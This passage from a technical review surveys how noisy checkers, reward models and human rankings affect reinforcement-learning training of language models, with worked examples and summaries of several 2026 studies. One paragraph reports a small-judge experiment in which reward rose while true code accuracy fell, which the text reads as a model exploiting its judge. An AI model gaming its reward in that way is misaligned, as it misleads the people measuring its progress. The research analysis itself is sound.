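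Dr. GRPO's benefit over GRPO on near-ties is smaller when the noise has a fixed size. Suppose half the groups contain real differences, half contain equally good responses, and the noise in every group has the same spread as the real differences. The groups of equally good responses then account for half of the total squared advantage in GRPO and a third in Dr. GRPO.

Selecting by rank also changes what training optimises for. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) propose a method in *Follow the Winners* that stores past attempts, draws small batches of them, and trains on the top few in each batch, ignoring how much they won by. They find that GRPO is risk-neutral, meaning it follows the average reward, while selecting winners favours attempts whose rewards vary. For example, one kind of response might earn 1.0 every time, and another 1.2 on 60% of tries and nothing otherwise. The second kind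 averages only 0.72 but wins 60% of direct comparisons. Noise in the scores counts as variation too, so keeping the best one of six favours responses with erratic scores.

### Noise that averages out and bias that doesn't

As with recorded labels, random errors with a mean of zero slow learning, while bias changes what the model learns. If the scorer adds 1.0 to D because it is long, GRPO's advantages for A, B, C and D become 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Only C is pushed down, even though D is the worst response.

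A reward model's errors are partly like random noise and partly like bias. The model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so scoring a response again doesn't reduce the error. The errors average out only across different responses, and only if they are unrelated to anything the language model can learn to produce more often. An error that seems random in a test set can become a bias once the language model has learned to produce the responses that benefit from it.

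### When a checker can be wrong

These effects are easier to study in mathematics and programming, because experimenters can know which answers are right. The reward is usually 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Checkers still make mistakes. Unit tests miss bugs, and a program that compares answers as text may reject a correct fraction written in a different form.

Two rates describe a checker. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the difference between them, J, decides the direction of training. A right answer earns J more than a wrong one on average. In their simplest model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

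$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python with artificial noise and found the same boundary. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

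Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not its final outcome. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Their equation gives exactly a doubling when half the answers are wrong and both error rates are 25%. But when only 1% of answers are wrong, the same noise makes training about nine times slower. With a perfect checker, a group with a rare wrong answer has nearly identical rewards, so dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies that answer's effect on the update. False rejections keep the standard deviation large, which removes this amplification.

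The rule also assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects all wrong answers except one kind, which it always accepts. If that kind initially makes up 5% of wrong answers, J is 0.85, which looks safe. But those answers receive an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for right answers, so long enough training can make them dominant, and J would then fall to −0.1. Rad and colleagues note that error rates can change as the model changes, in which case J describes only the current direction of training.

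El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with a fixed penalty for moving away from the reference model, noisy rewards lower the final accuracy even when J is positive. By their formula, a model that starts with half its answers right and has a penalty weight of 1 ends close to 100% with a perfect checker. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, it ends at about 82%, because noise weakens the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model ends near 100% with either checker.

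### Correcting the rewards

If developers know both error rates, they can correct the reward for each answer. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward r̃ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

The denominator of the corrected reward is J, which is 1 minus the two error rates. If 10% of wrong answers are accepted and 20% of right answers are rejected, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1 before rounding, and a wrong answer averages 0. Robust DPO removes the bias from flipped preference labels in the same way.

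Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. The team therefore divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, which it gets by subtracting the variance that the checker's errors would cause. This estimate can fail in small groups. If eight answers are all wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, error rates of 20% and 10% give an estimated true variance of −0.09. The method then uses a small positive floor, whose size determines how strongly this uninformative group affects the training update.

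In Dr. GRPO, the corrected reward needs no further adjustment. El Mansouri and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with artificial errors and then with real reward models. To estimate a reward model's error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. These are some of the final accuracies:

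| Model | Source of errors | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Artificial, 10% and 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Artificial, 40% and 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Artificial, 10% and 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Artificial, 40% and 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B reward model | – | 70.9% | 73.2% |
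| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B reward model | – | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped every time, but noise removal may not be the reason. The team used one pair of error rates for all prompts, and Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by a constant 1/J. Raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drift would have the same effect without changing the rewards. That would also explain how the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on clean rewards by more than five points. The team suggests that the correction acts as regularisation.

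The GRPO results show how much the runs vary. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the corrected reward alone, and 79.1% with both the corrected reward and the adjusted standard deviation. The first two methods compute the same advantages, so the 3.7-point difference between them must come from something other than the correction. The full method's gain over no correction is smaller than that difference.

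### How much noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested uncorrected GRPO without a penalty for drift. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 responses per prompt and a reward equal to the share of unit tests passed. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of the groups, drawing new errors each time a prompt came up. They ran three to six random seeds at each noise level and measured the share of tests passed on 90 other problems, using the correct results. The table gives the average of each run's best score:

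| Groups reversed | Seeds | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 90.0% |
| 5% | 3 | 88.8% |
| 10% | 6 | 89.4% |
| 15% | 4 | 89.2% |
| 20% | 4 | 89.6% |
| 25% | 4 | 88.4% |
| 30% | 4 | 88.0% |
| 40% | 4 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 4 | 59.9% |

The untrained model scored 48.7%. Picking each run's best score inflates the results somewhat, but two fixed checkpoints late in training gave similar results, with scores falling by less than 1 point at up to 20% noise and by about 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50% noise the model still improved, probably in part because the noise did not affect a fixed penalty for responses without a code block.

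Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if the experimenters reverse a share p of the groups, the average update is 1 − 2p times its clean value and keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. A group whose responses all earned the same reward still produces no update.

Independent errors can give equally correct answers in a group different advantages. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are right and a checker wrongly rejects each one independently with 10% probability. The checker rejects at least one answer in 81% of such groups. If it rejects exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. Dr. GRPO gives them −0.94 and +0.06.

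Over the same training period, Qwen3's best score was higher when Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for 10% of whole groups (89.1%) than when they independently reversed the rewards for 10% of responses (86.4%) or 10% of individual test results (85.4%). The independent versions had only two seeds each. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar gap, with one seed for each independent version.

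The team also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the results that should pass, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. These were single runs, and each judge graded a different model's output, so they can't show exactly which errors lowered the score. The rising reward and falling score are what one would expect if the model learned to exploit its judge.

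### From checkable answers to preferences

Group means and standard deviations are calculated the same way for any reward, including one that represents human preference, and training still favours whatever earns an above-average reward. The noise levels in these experiments are less applicable to preference rewards, because most of the errors were artificial and the experimenters drew new ones each time. A reward model trained on preferences has lasting errors, often tied to length or style. The online tests of the robust Plackett-Luce loss had errors of that kind, since a fixed reward model ranked the lists.

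Preferences also lack the two clear classes that J requires. The share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly could be used instead, but it also counts disagreements over near-ties and differences in taste as errors. It is 0.46 for a reward model that matches people 73% of the time. Error rates are also harder to estimate, because no edit reliably makes good advice worse for everyone in the way that changing a number reliably makes a correct solution wrong. In a small GPQA test by Plesner and colleagues, scores were 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of the groups reversed. This doesn't settle how noise affects training on preferences, because the test used multiple-choice science questions, which still have right and wrong answers, and one seed per setting.

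### Averaging several reward models

A reward model's errors matter more when the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weak. In the formula behind DPO, the best model's probability for a response grows exponentially with the response's reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that errors in the reward also have an exponential effect. If λ is the weight of the penalty, overrating a response by e multiplies its probability by exp(e/λ), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

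Suppose a starting model writes A, B, C and D equally often, with an average true score of 0.75. With correct rewards, weakening the penalty from 1 to 0.5 raises the best model's average true score from 1.04 to 1.25. If the reward model gives D a score of 2.0 instead of 0, the same change lowers the average from 0.63 to 0.46, and both values are below the starting model's 0.75.

One remedy is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant. In the earlier case, where the errors and the true scores have equal spread, averaging four models with independent errors raises the correlation with the true scores from 0.71 to 0.89, and averaging ten raises it to 0.95.

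The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. If the models share half of their error variance, ten of them reach a correlation of only 0.80, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.82. Training ten copies mainly removes the randomness of training. Models trained on the same preference labels will still share the errors in them, and removing those errors requires better labels.

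### Holding back where reward models disagree

An ensemble's disagreement is also useful as a warning. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to the same simple answer about who created Superman. Their variance-aware method makes it more expensive to raise the probability of responses with uncertain scores. Up to constants, it maximises the average of

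$$\hat r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where r̂ is the ensemble's average reward, σ² is the variance of its scores, and π₀ is the starting model. A response with a variance of 4 therefore pays four times as much as one with a variance of 1 for the same relative increase in probability.

Banerjee and colleagues aim to reduce the risk that training makes the model worse. They prove that their method carries no more of this risk than ordinary training when the errors are independent and normally distributed and the limits on how far the model can move are matched. To test the method, they trained GPT-2 eighty times with each approach, using the ten-model ensemble, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The estimated risk of ending below the starting model fell from 29% with ordinary training to 5% with their method. The average reward did not differ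 significantly (0.31 and 0.34, respectively), but the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012.

They also tested two other language models with three prompted judges, which gave each response a range of scores. The risk fell in all six combinations, with the largest drop from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 48% to 41%. In these tests, they drew the training reward at random from the judge's range and treated the midpoint as the true reward, so the noise was unbiased by design.

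Some of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty overall. Ordinary training in these experiments used a weight of 1, while a score range wider than about 3.5 points on a scale up to 100 gives a variance above 1. A model that changes less in training will vary less between runs, whichever responses the penalty targets. An ordinary run with the same average penalty would show how much the targeting adds. Banerjee and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the variances became more alike, but they made them more alike by narrowing the score range, which also lowered the penalty.

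### Reward spread as signal

Reducing the variation in rewards does not always help, because the model learns from the differences in reward between good and bad responses. A reward model that gave A, B, C and D scores of 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 would order every pair correctly, but Dr. GRPO's pushes would be a tenth of their normal size. With a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that writes all four equally often, the best model would write A 27% of the time, compared with 46% under the full scores. Accuracy on pairs is therefore not enough to judge how useful a reward model is for training.

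Noisy labels can cause this lack of spread, because random flips in the labels shrink the gaps between the rewards that the model learns. A reward model trained on such labels gives a weaker signal even when it ranks the responses correctly.

Right-or-wrong rewards vary most when the model answers a prompt correctly half the time. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, with a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers changes about 4.6 times more slowly when it is 10% than when it is 50%, and about 127 times more slowly when it is 1%. Learning is also slow on very hard prompts. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer, and those groups produce no update with a perfect checker.

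GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates from shrinking when the rewards are close together. This is useful if the small differences are real, but it enlarges the noise by the same factor. Scores of 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 with random errors of 0.01 rank the responses more reliably than scores of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 with errors of 0.5, although the second set has ten times the spread.

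## Adding human rankings to machine-ranked data

In most of the listwise experiments described so far, reward models or language models ranked the responses. Researchers who train on such lists acknowledge that these rankings may differ from people's. Corrected losses and ensembles of reward models do little to remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers. People can identify the machine's errors, but their time is expensive and their own rankings are noisy.

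Developers can train on merged human rankings, use a human-ranked sample to correct the machine's errors, send people only the lists that the machine ranks badly, or use human ratings to fix the scale of a reward. Merged human rankings have been tested directly with listwise losses. The evidence below for the other three uses comes from pairwise comparisons, ratings of paintings, or calculation.

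### Merging several people's rankings

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset built by more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote prompts and replies in 35 languages and ranked the replies. Rankers had instructions to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. Because individual preferences vary so much, several people ranked each set of replies, and the settings listed in the paper require three rankings.

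To merge the rankings, the team used a voting method called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. For each pair of responses, they counted how many people preferred each. They then went through the majorities from strongest to weakest, accepting each one unless it contradicted those already accepted. The accepted majorities determined the merged order.

Contradictions can arise even if every person's own ranking is consistent. Suppose seven people rank three of the responses in the worked example. Three choose the order A, B, C; two choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B.

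| Pair | Votes | Preferred by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 to 2 | A |
| B and C | 5 to 2 | B |
| C and A | 4 to 3 | C |

The majorities form a cycle, so no order can satisfy all three. Ranked pairs first accepts the two 5-to-2 majorities, A over B and B over C. It then skips the weaker 4-to-3 majority for C over A because it conflicts with them, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs is also less affected by a single bad ranking than the Borda count, the points system that Devine used. In the earlier example of two rankings A, B, C, D and one D, A, B, C, the Borda count put C last. Under ranked pairs, D loses to each of the others by two votes to one, so the merged order is correct. If each of the three judges independently ranks the worst response first in 10% of lists, at least two of them do so in only about 3% of lists.

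However, three rankings are not enough to break every cycle. When three people rank three responses and their majority preferences form a cycle, every majority is two to one. No majority is weaker than the others, so an arbitrary tie-break decides the order. If the responses are equally good and each person ranks them at random, such a cycle occurs about 6% of the time.

A merged order also hides how close the vote was. In the seven-vote example, it puts A above C although most voters preferred C to A, and a unanimous vote for A, B, C would produce the same order. Developers could keep the vote shares instead. In LiPO, the merged order gives A, B and C labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, while the vote shares give 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. With the vote-share labels, LiPO-λ gives the disputed pair A and C about a seventh of the weight it does with the merged-order labels.

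### Listwise training on human rankings

Liu and colleagues trained on OpenAssistant's merged rankings to see how the listwise losses do when people supply the order. They kept English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left about 2,600 prompts for training and 155 for validation. A model of 770 million parameters first learned to imitate the top-ranked replies and then trained on the rankings. PaLM 2 compared its answers with the top-ranked replies. The last column converts the win rates into wins, with a tie counted as half a win:

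| Loss | Win rate | Wins out of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| LiPO-λ | 27.1% | 42 |
| All pairs, equal weights | 25.5% | 39.5 |
| Plackett-Luce | 23.5% | 36.5 |

The losses ranked in the same order as in the team's human evaluation of summaries, but each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether human rankings are better than machine rankings. Testing that would require training on the same replies twice, once ranked by people and once by a reward model, and having people judge the results.

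People wrote most of the replies in the OpenAssistant dataset, which may make the rankings less useful for training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked outputs from the company's own model. Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on the OpenAssistant replies, and reinforcement learning then gave less consistent gains than OpenAI had reported. The chat rating of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. The team suspects that the source of the replies explains part of the difference. Training a reward model mostly on human writing gives it few examples of the mistakes language models make.

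### How much extra votes improve a label

Suppose each judge picks the better of two responses 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3+3\times0.75^2\times0.25=0.84$$

Five judges would raise this to 90%.

Real gains are smaller, partly because some pairs are harder than others. If judges are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 60% on the other half, their average is still 75%. A majority vote of three judges is right 97% of the time on the easy pairs and 65% on the hard ones, or 81% overall.

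Judges also make the same mistakes as one another. If some feature of the responses leads all three judges to the same answer, right or wrong, on a third of the pairs, the majority is again right about 81% of the time. Extra votes lower accuracy on pairs that most judges get wrong. If a fluent but false answer fools 60% of people, a single judge is right 40% of the time and a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

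### More judges or more lists

Three votes per pair cost three times as much as one, and the money could pay for more data instead. As described earlier, the amount of data needed to learn from noisy pairs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. With a single judge whose noise rate is 25%, learning takes 4 times as many pairs as with a perfect judge. A majority of three has a noise rate of 16%, which reduces this to 2.1 times as many pairs, but each pair takes three judgements, so the total is 6.3 times as many judgements. Labelling more pairs once each therefore takes about 37% fewer judgements than collecting three votes per pair.

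Three judges become the better choice when obtaining a pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a judgement, for example because an expert has to write each prompt.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse the same trade-off for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Let c be the price of scoring one attempt and σ²(c) the variance of the reward noise at that price. A budget B pays for B/c attempts, so the extra variance that noise adds to the gradient is at most proportional to

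$$\frac{c\,\sigma^2(c)}{B}$$

The best price c minimises c σ²(c), where σ²(c) is the noise variance at that price. If doubling the price always cuts the variance by more than half, the developer should buy the most accurate scores available. If it always cuts the variance by less than half, cheap scores and more attempts are better.

Averaging m independent judges falls exactly between these cases, because it costs m times as much as using one judge and divides the variance by m. But judges share some errors, so in practice averaging can't reduce the variance below a certain level. Timor and colleagues show that the cheapest scores are then the best choice.

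Their result is a theoretical limit for REINFORCE, and they don't test it on ranked lists. It also counts only the cost of scoring and the variance due to noise. With ranked lists, obtaining the prompt and responses has a cost too, and different lists would teach different things even if people ranked them all perfectly. Let f be the cost of obtaining a list, measured in judgements, V the variance between lists, and v the variance of one judge's noise. With m independent judges per list and a fixed budget, the total variance is proportional to

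$$(f+m)\left(V+\frac{v}{m}\right)$$

which is smallest at m = √(fv/V). If a list costs as much as nine judgements and the two variances are equal, three judges per list are best. If a model writes responses to public prompts, f is close to zero and one judge is enough. Some lists still need a second judge to measure how much people disagree.

### Correcting the machine with a human sample

In a large dataset, most lists will never have a human ranking. A random sample of human judgements can still correct an average over the whole dataset, such as the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. Suppose a machine has judged N items, and both the machine and people have judged a separate random sample of n. Let fᵢ be the machine's judgement of an item and hⱼ the human judgement. The corrected average is

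$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)$$

The first term is the machine's average, and the second is the average difference between people and the machine. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. For example, the machine might prefer the longer response in 70% of all pairs. If the machine prefers it in 71% of the sample and people prefer it in 61%, the corrected figure is 70% minus 10 percentage points, or 60%.

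The correction removes the machine's average bias relative to people, but the sample adds variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{h-f}^2}{n}$$

Here σ² is the variance across items of the quantity in its subscript. The human sample alone would give a variance of σ²ₕ/n. When N is very large, the machine's judgements therefore help only if the human-machine difference varies less than the human judgements do. If the two sets of judgements have the same spread, this requires a correlation between them above one half.

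For yes-or-no judgements that split evenly, adding machine rankings makes the estimate more precise only if the machine agrees with people more than 75% of the time. LiPO's ranking model matched 73% of human judgements on summaries, so adding its rankings would make the estimate slightly less precise than using the human sample alone.

The remedy is to multiply every machine judgement in the formula by a weight below 1. With the best weight, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human sample alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine judgements. The table assumes judgements that split evenly and a very large N:

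| Agreement with people | Variance compared with human sample alone, no weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120% | 84% |
| 73% | 108% | 79% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |

At 73% agreement, the weighted version reaches the same precision with about a fifth fewer human judgements.

Because a training loss is also an average, the same formula can correct it. Suppose a reward model ranks a list D, A, B, C and a person ranks it A, B, C, D. The correction adds the Plackett-Luce gradients for the person's order and subtracts those for the reward model's. In the worked example, the resulting gradient is −0.50 on A and +1.57 on D, so training raises A and strongly lowers D. If D is long and the reward model favours length, such corrections also offset the bias on lists that no person has ranked, because the model being trained learns to favour length less.

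With a small sample, the model may memorise the corrections instead. When the person and the machine disagree on a pair, the correction is ℓ(d) − ℓ(−d) = −d, where d is the score of the person's choice minus that of the other response. The correction therefore keeps falling as d grows. With 10,000 machine-ranked lists and 500 human-ranked ones, each human ranking also has 20 times the weight of a machine ranking. Robust DPO has the same weakness, and the same remedies apply.

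A human sample can also supply the flip rate that robust DPO needs. If people and the machine disagree on a share q of pairs, and people are wrong on a share e, independently of the machine, the machine's error rate is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

If the human and machine rankings disagree on 30% of pairs and the humans are wrong on 15%, the machine is wrong on about 21%. Using 30% as the flip rate would overcorrect. The calculation works best on pairs with an obvious winner, where little of the disagreement comes from near-ties.

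### Choosing which lists people rank

If people rank a random sample of the lists, many will be lists that the machine already ranks well. Suppose the machine gets 40% of labels wrong on a difficult fifth of the data and 15% wrong on the rest, while people get 15% wrong everywhere. The overall noise rate is 20%. Replacing a random tenth of the machine's labels with human ones lowers it to 19.5%. Replacing the same number only in the difficult fifth lowers it to 17.5%, which is five times the improvement.

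It is hard to know which lists those are. Many of the lists with the closest machine scores are near-ties, where people also disagree and mistakes do little harm. If the machine's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average quality lost to errors on a pair is the chance of an error times the gap in quality. This is 0.19 for a gap of 0.5, about 0.27 for gaps of 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.14 for a gap of 3.0. Pairs with a moderate gap are therefore the most useful to check.

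Selecting lists for human ranking by the machine's uncertainty also misses its confident mistakes. If a reward model gives D a score of 5.0 because D is long, the wide gap between D and the other responses makes the ranking look reliable, and the list isn't selected. Having people rank a random sample of lists can reveal that they and the machine differ on long answers, and developers can then send people more lists that contain long answers.

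If people rank some kinds of list more often than others, the average human-machine difference is no longer representative. Weighting each difference by the inverse of its list's chance of selection corrects this. If people rank half of the lists with long answers and 2% of the rest, the weights are 2 and 50. One odd ranking from the second group then counts fifty times, so it is better not to make the random share too small.

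Routing reduces noise only if people rank the lists they receive more accurately than the machine does. On difficult technical questions that may require experts, and their higher price has to be weighed against the reduction in noise.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Adding more judges doesn't settle a lasting disagreement between groups. If 60% of people prefer A to D and the rest prefer D, more votes only bring the recorded share for A closer to 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41.

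Majority voting exaggerates the larger group's preference. If 60% of people prefer A to B and three people vote on each pair, the recorded label favours A 65% of the time. With fifteen voters, it does so 79% of the time and the fitted gap grows to 1.31, although people's preferences are the same. The ranked pairs method has the same effect on lists. If 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C, D and 40% rank them in reverse, the merged ranking of a large group will almost always be A, B, C, D, which leaves out the minority's preference entirely.

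Who does the ranking also matters. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89% of their annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26. A few volunteers supplied a large share of the contributions, so their tastes probably count for too much. More rankings from the same volunteers would make the result more precise but no more representative. The human-machine correction likewise moves the model towards the average view of the people in the sample.

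### Fixing the scale of a reward

A ranking doesn't set a scale for the distances between responses. LiPO-λ, PRO and Dr. GRPO use distances from a reward model, so they give some prompts too much influence if the model's scale varies from one kind of prompt to another.

The Bradley-Terry model does imply a unit, but it gets that unit from how often people disagree. A vote of 60% to 40% gives a gap of 0.41, whether everyone slightly prefers A or two groups hold strong and opposite views. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, separate quality from disagreement by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is then

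$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for individual responses. Each records whether the response's value reaches a fixed threshold, and the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ might stand for "acceptable" and "good". If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of reaching them, and zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), then

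$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, a response that 93% of people find acceptable and 69% find good has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that 69% find acceptable and 57% find good has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, so opinions about it differ much more. The first threshold alone could not distinguish a wider spread from a lower mean, because 69% above 0 also fits a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

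Training combines two losses. One is on the comparisons, with vote shares as targets, and the other is on the anchors, which sort responses into bad, normal and good. Fang and colleagues report that their reward models did better than the baselines on four datasets with divided votes. They also report better results when they used the rewards to train language models or to pick the best of several responses. The reward models were trained on pairs, so the experiments did not test listwise training.

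The anchors in these experiments came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The team mentions human ratings only as an option. Machine anchors fix the scale, but the scale is the machine's and includes its biases. They also come from a single score per response, which contains no direct evidence of how much people disagree about that response. Ratings from several people would provide that evidence.

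Zhao and colleagues had experts rate and compare Chinese paintings, and used some of the ratings as anchors. For these anchors, they chose paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, spread across the scale from 1 to 5. They scored all the paintings from the pairwise comparisons using Elo, the rating system from chess, and after each pass through the data moved the anchors' scores part of the way towards their human ratings. Finally, they converted the scores to the 1–5 scale using a formula fitted to the anchors.

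As a check, the team repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two methods differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. Some of this agreement comes from using the same anchors in both methods, which would bring their results closer even if the anchors were wrong. The team chose its anchors from paintings the experts agreed on, so the scale is least certain for paintings that divide them.

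The experts compared only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. In a test with substitute data, rankings from half the pairs correlated at 0.986 with rankings from all of them. People who rank long lists may be able to skip many comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues then scored about 3,000 unlabelled paintings without human help. A vision-language model compared every pair in a reference set of 50 paintings, then compared each remaining painting with ten of those. This took about 31,000 comparisons, instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair. The model's rank correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709 after training on these scores. The model also supplied the scores for the reference set, so its biases there could affect the scores of every other painting. Having people rate those 50 paintings would put the machine's comparisons on a human rating scale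 with little human effort. The same design could work for responses to a single prompt.
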